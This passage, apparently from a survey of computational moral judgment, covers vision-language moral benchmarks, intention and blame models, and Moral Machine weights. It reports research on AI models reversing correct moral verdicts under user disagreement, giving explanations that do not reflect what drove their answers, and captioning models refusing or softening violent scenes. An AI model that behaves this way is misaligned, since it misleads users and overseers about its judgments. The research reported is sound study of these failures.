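The value of *m* is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical and −1 if they share no labels. For example, if a picture has the labels care and loyalty and a caption has only care, they share one label out of two, so *m* = 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.

The moral loss compares this overlap with the cosine similarity *s* of the two embeddings. Leaving out a scaling factor, the two formulas are

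L_moral = average of (*s* − *m*)²

L_total = (1 − λ) × L_CLIP + λ × L_moral

The average covers pictures paired with the captions of other pictures. If the picture and caption above have a similarity of 0.6, they add (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 to the sum, and training pushes them apart. λ sets how much the moral labels count. When λ is zero, the objective is the same as ordinary CLIP's. Condez and colleagues got their best results with λ at 0.4 and 0.5.

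The Socio-Moral Image Database was too small for this kind of training, so Condez and colleagues used it to train a classifier, which then labeled pictures from two larger collections. Only 2,401 of the 15,000 pictures in the final set had labels based on human ratings. The researchers captioned the pictures with another model, which they chose because it describes violent scenes accurately. Many captioning models refuse to describe such scenes or tone them down. A caption that described a beating as "two men outdoors" would leave the morally relevant feature out of the training data.

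To test the result, the researchers took one picture at a time and ranked the others by similarity to it. They counted a picture as a match if it shared at least one moral label with the first. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards placing matches near the top, rose from 42.1 for CLIP to 71.7 for the best version of MoralCLIP. When they used pictures to search for captions, the score rose from 39.8 to 64.4. Ordinary training on the same pictures and captions, without the labels, raised the picture-search score only to 43.0, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

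For example, given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP retrieved other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP retrieved images of people working together, two people in conversation and someone with a dog.

It is less certain whether MoralCLIP groups pictures as people would. Condez and colleagues asked people to label 200 pictures and compared the majority's labels with the classifier's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. The researchers conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns, but on authority it agreed with people barely more than chance. People also disagreed a good deal with one another, so better labels may be hard to get.

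A moral theme also carries much less information than a morally relevant feature. MoralCLIP would place a picture of two people shaking hands on a fraud near other scenes of cooperation. It gives the photograph of the men on the grass a single position, perhaps between harm and care, which doesn't show that the answer depends on whether the man underneath agreed.

### Three ways to get a picture wrong

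A tester can show a vision-language model an image of a kneeling man and ask whether he is acting wrongly. Suppose he is, and the evidence is a knife beside his hand. If the model ends up judging the act acceptable, it may have failed to detect the knife, or detected it but treated it as irrelevant. It may also have called the act wrong at first, then changed its verdict because the user objected.

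These failures need different remedies, and a tester can measure them in turn. In an invented test with 100 pictures, a model mentions the decisive fact in 90 when asked for a description. It then gives the right verdict on 63 of those 90, and keeps it on 42 of the 63 after an objection. The share that survives all three steps is

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.42

Perfect visual perception would raise this only to about 0.47 if the other two rates stayed the same. A developer who saw only the final score might try to improve the wrong part.

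Benchmarks that ask only for a verdict do not make this separation. *Moralise* (2025) makes it only partly. It contains 2,481 pairs of real photographs and texts on 13 moral topics, from personal integrity to justice in society. Labels give each pair's topic and whether the violation is in the picture or in the words. If a model does badly when the violation is in the picture, the tester can trace the errors to the picture, but cannot tell whether the model missed an object or its moral relevance.

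### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

One way to rule out perception errors is to check that a model can extract the facts from a picture, and then see whether it uses them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models the same dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model read a short text. In the second, it saw a video-game-style scene with the dilemma's text printed in the picture. In the third, it described that picture and copied out the printed words, then decided from its own notes.

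In one set of dilemmas, only the numbers changed, from sacrificing ten lives to save one to sacrificing one life to save ten. With text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 in the worst case to 0.6 in the best. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA 34B rarely acted when given text but nearly always acted when given pictures, even when acting killed more people than it saved. Decisions from notes were mostly similar to decisions from text. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than most models, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

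All the models could copy the printed text almost perfectly, so misreading is unlikely to explain the results. But they may still not have attended to the numbers when deciding. Writing notes forces a model to put the numbers into words first, which may be why its decisions then resemble those it makes from text. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast, intuitive human thinking in the models, but their experiments do not test this against the simpler explanation that the models overlook the numbers unless they write them down.

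Not every change Yang and colleagues found was for the worse. Models that read the text preferred to save the young over the old and women over men, and these preferences nearly disappeared with pictures. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss, but the German commission on self-driving vehicles would have welcomed a model that ignored age. A model that ignores how many people die is much harder to defend.

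### When the picture should change the verdict

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which the picture itself matters, unlike Yang and colleagues' test, where the printed words already gave the dilemma. It paired 8,444 computer-generated pictures with 21,977 possible actions, usually several per picture. In one example, an overheated person accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. That sounds risky, but the picture shows a worried adult helping in a public place in daylight, and people rated the act as neutral. Three people rated each action from 1 to 5 and reported whether their judgment depended on the words, the picture or both. The picture mattered for 82 percent of the actions.

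The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of actions that shared a picture and had average ratings at least one point apart. The models put the better action first in 53 to 62 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. A single human rater agreed with the other two raters 72 percent of the time, so people also find the task hard, though much less so than the models do.

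The same models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, which shows how misleading an overall score can be. A common version of this measure adds up the human ratings in the order the model chose, dividing the second by log₂ 3, and compares the total with that for the correct order. For two actions rated 4 and 3, the wrong order scores

(3 + 4 / log₂ 3) / (4 + 3 / log₂ 3) = 5.52 / 5.89 = 0.94

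A model could therefore get this pair backward and still seem to do very well.

Park and colleagues also asked whether the models' explanations relied on the picture. A second model checked whether each verdict would still follow without the picture. In cases where people had needed the picture, between 54 and 79 percent of explanations relied on the words alone or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, even though it almost never invented visual details. The percentages are rough, since the checking model agreed with human checkers on only 71.5 percent of a sample.

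The researchers then replaced pictures with a gray patch and asked for the ratings again. The rating often stayed the same, even when the original explanation had seemed to depend on the picture. This test alone cannot show whether a model missed a detail or saw it and gave it no weight. But many explanations described the scene and then reached a verdict that followed from the words alone, which suggests the models saw the details but didn't weigh them.

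### Norms in first-person video

A robot must also choose what to do next as a scene unfolds. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tests this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. For each question, the model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Keeping a distance would be safest, but cooperation calls for helping, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there. Many of the questions concern politeness or personal space, so the test covers social norms in general, not just moral ones.

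People got both answers right 92.4 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 percent with the video and 22.1 percent without it. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 percent, so the video clearly helped the model. These scores date from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The results from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 on *MM-SCALE* are more recent, but that test uses still pictures and asks for ratings, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much models have improved.

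To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote for 100 of the questions. They attribute more than 70 percent of errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to perception. But they use "perception" narrowly, for tasks such as recognizing objects, and count misreading a situation as a failure of reasoning. In one video, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. It may have identified the people and their positions correctly, but it misunderstood what they were doing. That is a failure of moral perception in the sense used for the hospital robot. The written reasoning may also be a poor record of what caused an answer, as the gray patches suggest.

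### Dropping a verdict under pressure

A model that judges a picture correctly may still change its verdict. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models cases from *Moralise* and then tried five ways of changing their verdicts. These methods were meant to leave the moral facts of each case unchanged, so the study is a form of invariance testing.

| Change | Verdicts reversed, average (%) |
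|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer with words that contradict its verdict | 62.8 |
| A user who keeps disagreeing, for up to five turns | 59.1 |
| A misleading justification added to the question | 42.5 |
| A misleading justification printed in the picture | 24.7 |
| A check mark or cross drawn on the picture | 12.5 |

Larger models were not reliably more stable. Repeated disagreement reversed about 90 percent of verdicts from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and about 14 percent from the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3. Telling models to follow their safety policies, review their answers or restate the case without misleading content restored, on average, 22 to 38 percent of the reversed verdicts.

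A model's verdicts can also be stable because it takes in little of the picture. Marks drawn on the picture changed only about 2 percent of verdicts from LLaVA 1.5 7B, one of the oldest models in the test, while a user's disagreement changed 91 percent. Liu and colleagues think that such models barely use the picture. A low rate of reversals therefore means little unless the tester also checks that the model can interpret the picture.

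Some reversals may be reasonable. The misleading justifications included legal and cultural background that a model has no way to identify as invented. If a user says that the kneeling man is a police officer making a lawful arrest, the verdict on the photograph should probably change.

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having the user disagree without offering new evidence. Thirteen models judged whether a picture was morally wrong, were told that the user disagreed, and judged it again. On 1,264 photographs from *Moralise*, the open models reversed 34 percent of their verdicts on average, and the proprietary ones 7 percent. On 600 computer-generated pictures from M³oralBench (now MM-MoralBench), a benchmark based on moral foundations theory, the rates were 43 and 16 percent.

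Because the pictures have correct answers, Rabby and colleagues could separate harmful reversals from helpful ones:

error introduction = right verdicts that became wrong / all right first verdicts

error correction = wrong verdicts that became right / all wrong first verdicts

On *Moralise*, disagreement led InternVL3.5-38B to reverse 61 percent of its correct verdicts and 72 percent of its wrong ones. If it had judged 60 of 100 pictures correctly at first, disagreement would have made about 37 of those verdicts wrong and corrected about 29 of the other 40. The model seems to have changed its verdicts whether or not they were right.

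Most of the open models moved more often from approval to condemnation than the other way. Some of this is probably not moral reasoning, since Qwen2-VL-2B called almost every picture wrong after the user disagreed, including those it had just approved. GPT-4o often withdrew its judgment instead of reversing it, and the share of pictures on which it gave no definite verdict rose from 22 to 45 percent after disagreement. Its reversal rate of only 2.5 percent on *Moralise* therefore makes it seem steadier than it was, because a reversal counts only if both verdicts are definite.

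Rabby and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to reason step by step from what it could see and to ignore disagreement that the picture did not support. This cut reversals by Qwen3-VL-2B on *Moralise* from 27 to 0.7 percent, but raised them for a larger Qwen model on the generated pictures. In the second, they deleted the conversation, had the model judge the picture five more times and took a majority vote. This cut reversals by InternVL3.5-38B on *Moralise* from 66 to 7 percent.

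Both remedies would cause a problem in the example of the men on the grass. If the user objects that the men are brothers who wrestle every Sunday, the objection supplies the fact missing from the photograph. Under the first remedy, the model would ignore that fact because it is not visible, and under the second, the fact would be deleted.

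## Working out who caused and who intended a harm

People judge the same outcome differently depending on what caused it, whether anyone foresaw or intended it, and whether someone could have prevented it. They would judge the photograph of the men on the grass differently if they knew the men were brothers who wrestle every Sunday. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of a person who raises a hand and hits someone getting up from a chair. If the person was only trying to answer a question, the blow hurts just as much but no longer looks like an assault.

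Cushman (2008) measured how much these facts matter by varying them one at a time. In one of the stories, described in *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015), Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she believes the weld will burn her partner, and whether she causes a burn. Participants' ratings of how wrong her act was depended on her beliefs and desires and hardly at all on whether anyone got burned. Their ratings of blame also depended on her beliefs and desires, but rose if there was a burn. A program's designers therefore have to specify whether it is judging wrongness or blame, since the two judgments have different inputs.

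Bad outcomes seem to increase blame in two ways. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Kneer and Machery in which people inferred more carelessness from a severe harm than from a minor one, and punished the severe harm more even after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness. Knowing what someone intended is also different from using that knowledge to judge them. Participants doing a distracting task can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they condemn accidents more harshly than they would without the distraction.

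### Mikhail's moral grammar

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes that people make moral judgments using rules they may be unable to state, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. On his account, the mind puts events in order, works out which caused which, and marks their effects as good or bad. It then infers what the person intended, assuming, unless there is evidence otherwise, that people aim at good effects and not bad ones. Finally, it identifies acts recognized in law, such as battery, which is harmful contact without consent.

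The result is a tree. In the simplified trees below, each step on the trunk is a means to the step above it, and side effects branch off to the right.

```
SWITCH                               FOOTBRIDGE

save the five                        save the five
     |                                    |
turn the trolley -- it hits the one  stop the trolley
     |                                    |
throw the switch                     trolley hits the man -- he dies

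|
                                     push the man
```

Mikhail explains people's verdicts with two rules borrowed from law and philosophy. One prohibits intentional battery. The other, the principle of double effect, allows an otherwise forbidden act if the person intends only its good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no better option exists. In both cases the trolley hits someone who hasn't consented. In the switch case the contact is on a side branch, so the principle of double effect can excuse it. In the footbridge case it is on the trunk, because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man, and saving five people doesn't lift the prohibition.

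The rules apply to the shape of the tree, so they can treat very different stories alike. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail gives the footbridge case the same legal label, battery and homicide, as a case in which a surgeon kills a patient to transplant his organs.

Some evidence suggests that people follow such rules without knowing it. In an experiment that Guglielmo reviews, 68 percent of participants could not adequately justify treating intended harm as worse than harm that was a side effect. However, people would also struggle to justify verdicts that came from an emotional reaction, as dual-process theory suggests for cases like the footbridge. Mikhail also argues that the moral grammar is innate, though he describes the support for this as modest. A programmer can use the trees without accepting that claim.

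The trees have two drawbacks for a programmer. They give yes-or-no verdicts, while people's approval comes in degrees. They also rely on a default assumption about what the person intended, but a bystander who throws the switch might be trying to save five people, or might hate the man on the side track.

### Inferring intention from a choice

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that estimates how likely each explanation is. The model starts from an influence diagram, a chart of a decision with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, such as whether to throw the switch. State nodes are facts that follow from those choices, such as which track the trolley takes and whom it hits. Utility nodes give the utility of the results, a number for how good they are by the agent's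 standards. Arrows show which nodes depend on which.

The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan σ with the highest expected utility, which is the utility *U* of each possible outcome ζ weighted by its probability under that plan:

EU(σ) = Σ *P*(ζ | σ) × *U*(ζ)

The model then finds the best outcome the agent can foresee from the chosen plan. This outcome includes side effects, so to separate them from what the agent intended, the model removes part of the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent was acting because of the missing part, and the model counts that part as intended. Otherwise, the missing part was a side effect. When several combinations of nodes pass this test, the model keeps only the smallest.

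Both trolley cases can be worked with small numbers. Count +1 for each person who lives and −1 for each who dies, and subtract 0.1 for doing anything at all. (The original model also includes a small cost of acting, but the figure of 0.1 is invented.)

| Case | Part removed | Value of acting | Value of doing nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Nothing | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | −5 + 1 = −4 | Act |
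| Switch | What happens to the one | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | −5 | Act |
| Switch | What happens to the five | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | 1 | Do nothing |
| Footbridge | Nothing | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | −5 + 1 = −4 | Act |
| Footbridge | The man's death | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | −5 | Act |
| Footbridge | The trolley hitting the man | −5 + 1 − 0.1 = −4.1 | −5 + 1 = −4 | Do nothing |

In the switch case, the bystander would act even if the one person were not there, so hitting him is a side effect. In the footbridge case, pushing the man achieves nothing unless the trolley hits him, so the collision is intended. The result in the last row depends on the penalty for acting, because without it both plans would score −4 and the test would give no clear answer.

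Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also analyzed the loop case, which has the same structure as the footbridge case. The side track curves back to the main one, so a diverted trolley will still kill the five unless the body of the man on the loop stops it. In their model, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, since the plan would work equally well if he survived. This is slightly awkward, because the model classifies the act as wrong only if being hit by a trolley counts as a harm in itself. Mikhail's rule has the same feature, since it prohibits battery whether or not anyone intends a death.

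The model also evaluates whole plans. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch on the side track can send the trolley down an empty branch before it reaches the five. Throwing the first switch seems terrible until an observer infers that the agent means to throw the second one too. The model makes this inference because the best plan uses both switches and kills nobody.

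So far the agent's values have been given, but an observer has to infer them from what the agent does. The model uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(intention, desires, norm | act) ∝ *P*(act | intention) × *P*(intention | desires, norm) × *P*(desires, norm)

The program generates an agent with random desires, computes what that agent would do, and keeps the agent only if its choice matches the observed act. After many rounds, the program estimates the probability that the observed agent intended harm as the share of kept agents who intended it.

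Suppose that 5 percent of bystanders want whoever is on the side track dead, and everyone else wants to save as many people as possible. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, both groups would throw the switch, so seeing someone throw it leaves the probability of malice at 5 percent. With one person on the main track and two on the side track, only the malicious would throw it, so the probability rises to 100 percent. The real model allows for errors in how agents weigh lives, which makes the change less extreme. It also allows for norms, so if the one person on the main track is the agent's brother, observers can explain the choice by loyalty rather than malice.

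The last step turns these estimates into a permissibility score between 0 and 1. Let *h* be the probability that the agent intended harm, and let Δ be the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Then

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(1 − *h* − 0.7)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3Δ))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

In both the switch and footbridge cases, Δ = 5 − 1 = 4, so the lives score is 0.77. If an observer is sure that the bystander at the switch intended no harm, *h* = 0 and the intention score is 0.89. If being hit by a trolley counts as a harm, *h* = 1 in the footbridge case and the intention score is 0.01. This gives

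switch: 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.87

footbridge: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.16

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model by asking 100 online participants about Hank, a man who throws a switch. The 11 scenarios had one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether his act was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track or to save those on the main track, and whether he thought all lives or only those of loved ones should count. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95.

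The fit is excellent, but it supports only part of the model. The researchers set the parameters using the same answers they were trying to explain. More importantly, every arrangement had the layout of the switch case, so the plan never required the trolley to hit anyone. The experiment shows that the model captures how people infer desires from choices. The researchers supported the distinction between means and side effects with an earlier finding that people approve less of throwing the switch in the loop case.

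The model would also give the loop and footbridge cases the same score because it has no term for physical contact. In the experiment where people struggled to justify their verdicts, they treated harm through contact as a separate consideration. A designer could add a contact term, but would then have another parameter to fit.

*Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model that also handles some of the perception, starting from moving scenes instead of written cases. It combines a physics model, which computes what an agent's action caused, with a model of what the action reveals about the agent's mind.

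### The order of questions behind blame

A visitor can lie on a hospital floor for 20 minutes because several people did nothing, some of whom never saw her. The trolley models have little to offer here, because their agents know the whole situation and choose deliberately. The path model of blame also covers carelessness. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe it as a set of questions that people ask in order:

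1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent's reasons justify it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

The answer to the third question determines which of the last two applies. An observer needs to ask about reasons only if the act was deliberate, and about whether the harm was preventable only if it was an accident. If no agent was involved, the observer may be sad or angry but has nobody to blame.

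Suppose that four people walked past the visitor.

| Who walked past | Intentional? | Next question | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon who saw her but was running to a cardiac arrest | Yes | Did the reason justify it? Probably | Little |
| A salesman who saw her but wanted his lunch | Yes | Did the reason justify it? No | A great deal |
| A nurse on her rounds who was reading her phone | No | Should she have noticed, and could she? Yes to both | Some |
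| A patient whose view was blocked by a linen cart | No | Could he have noticed? No | None |

The second question is hard because the answer depends on how the event is described. None of the four caused the visitor to collapse, so if the norm-violating event is her collapse, all of them escape blame at that point. If the event is that she lay there without help, each of them contributed by not stopping. A program that follows the path model therefore has to start with a good description of the event and treat a failure to act as a possible cause.

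Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from judgments of wrongness partly because blame requires evidence. People can call something just wrong without explaining why, but it would be odd to say that the salesman deserves blame without giving grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* connects this requirement to the harm that blaming can do, which communities limit by setting standards of evidence. A machine that stored its answers to the five questions could produce them when someone challenged its verdict.

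Guglielmo reports that when people hear about a bad event and can ask for more information, they do so in the order the path model predicts, even under strong time pressure. But the model has no formula for how much blame to assign. To program it, a designer would have to decide, for example, how much more blame the salesman deserves than the nurse.

### When the verdict comes first

In the path model, people use information about cause and intention to assign blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call such theories "blame-late" and contrast them with "blame-early" theories, in which people first condemn someone and then interpret the facts to fit. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, defends a blame-early theory in which people react at once to how bad an event or person seems, and then review the evidence in a way that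 favors blame.

In one of Alicke's experiments, a man causes a car accident while speeding home. Participants thought he was more responsible for causing the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present. In other studies, a man shoots an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. People judged the shooter more negligent if the intruder was the boyfriend, though he had acted the same way in both cases.

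Joshua Knobe found a similar pattern in judgments of intention. The head of a company approves a profitable program and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally when the program harms it, but most say he did not help it intentionally when the program helps. Knobe concluded that moral judgments are part of how people understand intention.

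These findings are a problem for any model that works out intention first and uses it to reach a verdict. Guglielmo, who helped develop the path model, replies that bad outcomes and bad character are often evidence. Someone who hides cocaine may be more reckless than someone who hides a present, and a man who shoots his daughter's boyfriend perhaps should have known who might be in the house. In the four intruder studies for which he gives figures, the outcome affected blame mainly through perceived negligence. The average correlation was 0.42 for this indirect route and 0.17 for the direct effect, which was significant in only one study.

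His reply to Knobe is stronger. People expect a decent person to try to prevent harm, so an executive who is indifferent to a harm seems to accept it, but one who is indifferent to a benefit doesn't seem to want it. When researchers changed the stories to make the executive's attitudes more comparable, people judged harming and helping equally intentional. Few people called either effect intentional when they could say instead that he brought it about knowingly. In another version, the program's side effect was either breaking a Nazi law, which was good, or complying with it, which was bad. People called the effect intentional 81 percent of the time when the program broke the law and 30 percent when it complied. Violating a norm seems to matter more here than doing something bad.

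The reply to Alicke is less conclusive. Perceived negligence would also mediate the effect if people exaggerated negligence to justify their anger, so the correlations don't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear how cocaine in the driver's house could be evidence about what caused the crash, rather than about how recklessly he drove.

The results of studies on political opponents are hard to explain as reasonable inference. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Monroe and Malle, two of the path model's developers, in which learning that a violation was accidental or had a good reason reduced strong partisans' blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. In another study, participants attributed more intention to political or racial outsiders than to members of their own group, even though the information was identical. Niemi and Young (2014) suggest further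 possible exceptions in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, and Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may go back and forth between blame and causal reasoning.

The Kleiman-Weiner model can represent the reasonable version of this influence, in which evidence of bad character raises the prior probability that an agent wants to do harm and so changes the inferred intention without bias. The model has no mechanism for a moral verdict to change how the facts are judged afterward. A designer who wants to predict what juries or partisans will say would need to add one.

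A designer who wants the machine to judge well should prevent that feedback, for example by having the program estimate what caused the crash before receiving the driver's reason for speeding. A tester could then replace the cocaine with a present and run the case again. The estimate of the driver's recklessness might reasonably change, but the estimate of what caused the crash should not.

### Harm aversion in choosing, judging and predicting

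People also draw conclusions about character from what others do, and use them to predict what those people will do next. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, review experiments that use one simple model to study choices, blame and character together. In the basic task, a participant chooses between two options, one of which brings the participant more money but gives an anonymous person more electric shocks. Let Δ*m* be the extra money and Δ*s* the extra shocks. The value of the more harmful option is

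*V*(harm) = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where κ measures the participant's aversion to causing harm. The probability of choosing that option is

*P*(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*V*(harm)))

where a higher β means that choices follow the values more consistently.

Suppose the harmful option offers 10 more units of money and 5 more shocks, and β is 1. For someone with κ = 0.3, the value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and the probability of taking the money is above 99 percent. For someone with κ = 0.7, the value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and the probability is about 38 percent. The two options are equally attractive when each extra shock brings κ / (1 − κ) extra units of money. This is 0.43 units for the first person and 2.33 for the second, more than five times as much.

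The researchers estimated κ separately for shocks to the participant and shocks to a stranger. On average, participants would give up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one.

When participants judged other people's choices in the task, they assigned more blame for more shocks and less blame when the harmful option had brought a larger profit. How participants themselves traded money against another person's pain partly predicted these judgments. Those with a higher κ for others gave more weight to the shocks and less to the profit.

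To infer character, an observer estimates another person's κ from that person's choices. Participants in these experiments watched two agents, one of whom demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the other. They predicted each choice and then learned whether they were right. In simplified form, the model revises the observer's estimate μ after each choice like this:

new μ = old μ + uncertainty × prediction error

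For example, an observer who estimates an agent's κ at 0.5 might expect the agent to turn down an offer, then see the agent accept it. If the prediction error is −0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.4. If the observer was already fairly sure of the agent's character, with an uncertainty of 0.05, the estimate falls only to 0.475. This model accounted for 87 percent of the variance in predictions in laboratory studies and 76 percent online, and it outperformed a simpler model in which the rate of learning doesn't depend on uncertainty.

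Participants were less certain about the bad agent than about the good one, and revised their opinion of the bad agent more readily. The difference disappeared when they estimated how well people played basketball, so it isn't a general feature of learning about others. Yu and colleagues suggest that this readiness to revise bad opinions could make forgiveness easier.

An agent's reputation also changed how people judged particular choices. Both the pain and the profit affected blame more when the bad agent made the choice. Participants may have used reputation to guess at motives, but not at consequences, because they could see the exact amounts.

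The model's simplicity makes these comparisons possible, but κ measures only the rate at which someone trades money against pain. Someone might refuse to profit from shocks because another person's pain matters a great deal to them, or because money earned that way is worth less to them. A brain-imaging study supported the second explanation. In people more reluctant to harm others than themselves, a brain region that responds to reward reacted less to money earned by shocking someone else. Two people with the same κ could therefore behave differently in the hospital corridor, where the visitor needs help and nobody is offering money to leave her there.

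## Learning from people how much each feature counts

The number κ in the shock experiments measures a single trade-off, between money and another person's pain. Most situations have more morally relevant features than that, so a machine needs many weights or some substitute for them. One approach is to list the features in advance, estimate a weight for each from people's choices, and add the weights up. A hospital that built its robot this way could look up how much a visitor's coat counted and set that weight to zero. The alternative is to train a neural network on many situations and people's verdicts about them, so that it produces verdicts directly. The network can handle situations that nobody thought to list, but nobody can look up how much each feature counts.

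### Weights from the Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) took the first approach, using data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. In each dilemma the car can stay on course or swerve, and each option saves some characters and kills others. There are twenty kinds of character, including old men, female doctors and animals.

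The model first describes each option as a vector, a list of 24 numbers that count who would survive and in what circumstances. If an option saves two old men and an old woman who are crossing against the light, the entry for old men is 2, the entry for old women is 1 and the entry for a red light is 3. A table of zeros and ones then converts the 24 numbers into 18 more abstract features. An old woman counts toward both "old" and "female", so these pedestrians give "old" a value of 3. The utility of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight *w* that a person gives it:

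*u*(option) = *w*₁ × feature₁ + *w*₂ × feature₂ + …

A formula like the one from the shock experiments turns the difference between the two utilities into the probability that the person will choose to swerve:

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(swerve) − *u*(stay)))

Suppose, with invented weights, that saving an adult counts 1.0, saving a child counts 1.3 and swerving costs 0.4. If the car can swerve to save two adults or stay on course to save one child, then

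*u*(swerve) = 2 × 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.6

*u*(stay) = 1.3

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57

For someone who counts a child as 1.9, the difference becomes 1.6 − 1.9 = −0.3, and the chance of swerving falls to 43 percent.

Anyone can read these weights and change them. A carmaker that accepted the German commission's ban on using victims' ages could set the weights for "young" and "old" to zero. But the researchers wrote the table of features by hand, and nothing outside it can affect a verdict. The vectors record who lives but not whether a death is a means or a side effect, so without an extra feature the model would treat pushing a man off a footbridge much like throwing a switch. Adding up weights also means that a large enough benefit can outweigh any prohibition, so no finite weight could express an absolute one. If a child counts 1.9, for example, saving three adults (3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6)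 outweighs saving the child.

### Using a group to learn about a person

A visitor to the Moral Machine typically judges 13 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals' values and their group's values together. It assumes that the weights of each person *i* in a group *g* come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in 18 dimensions:

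*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵍ is the group's average for each weight. The matrix Σᵍ describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant is evidence about both weights.

A simplified example shows how much the group matters. Suppose 20 percent of a group give a child a weight of 1.9 and the rest give a weight of 1.3. A new member is asked eight times whether to save two adults or a child, and chooses the child every time. Each answer is e^0.3 = 1.35 times as likely from someone who uses the higher weight. The odds that the new member uses the higher weight rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.35⁸ = 2.8, which is a probability of 73 percent. If half the group used the higher weight, the same eight answers would give a probability of 92 percent.

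To test the model, Kim and colleagues took 130,000 decisions from 10,000 visitors. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. The first used a weight for each character, shared by everybody, the second used shared weights for the abstract features, and the third gave each person separate weights with no group level connecting them. The hierarchical model predicted more accurately than all three, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The third model did not improve with more people, because one person's answers could not inform its predictions about another.

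The model also predicted response times, which it had not been fitted to. Among 1,727 American visitors, decisions took longer when the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50 percent, as expected if close utilities make a choice hard. But crowded pictures also take longer to read, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

All of these predictions are about the game that supplied the data, so they do not show that the weights hold outside it. Kim and colleagues also leave open how to combine many people's weights into one policy for a car.

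### Ethical assumptions in the prior

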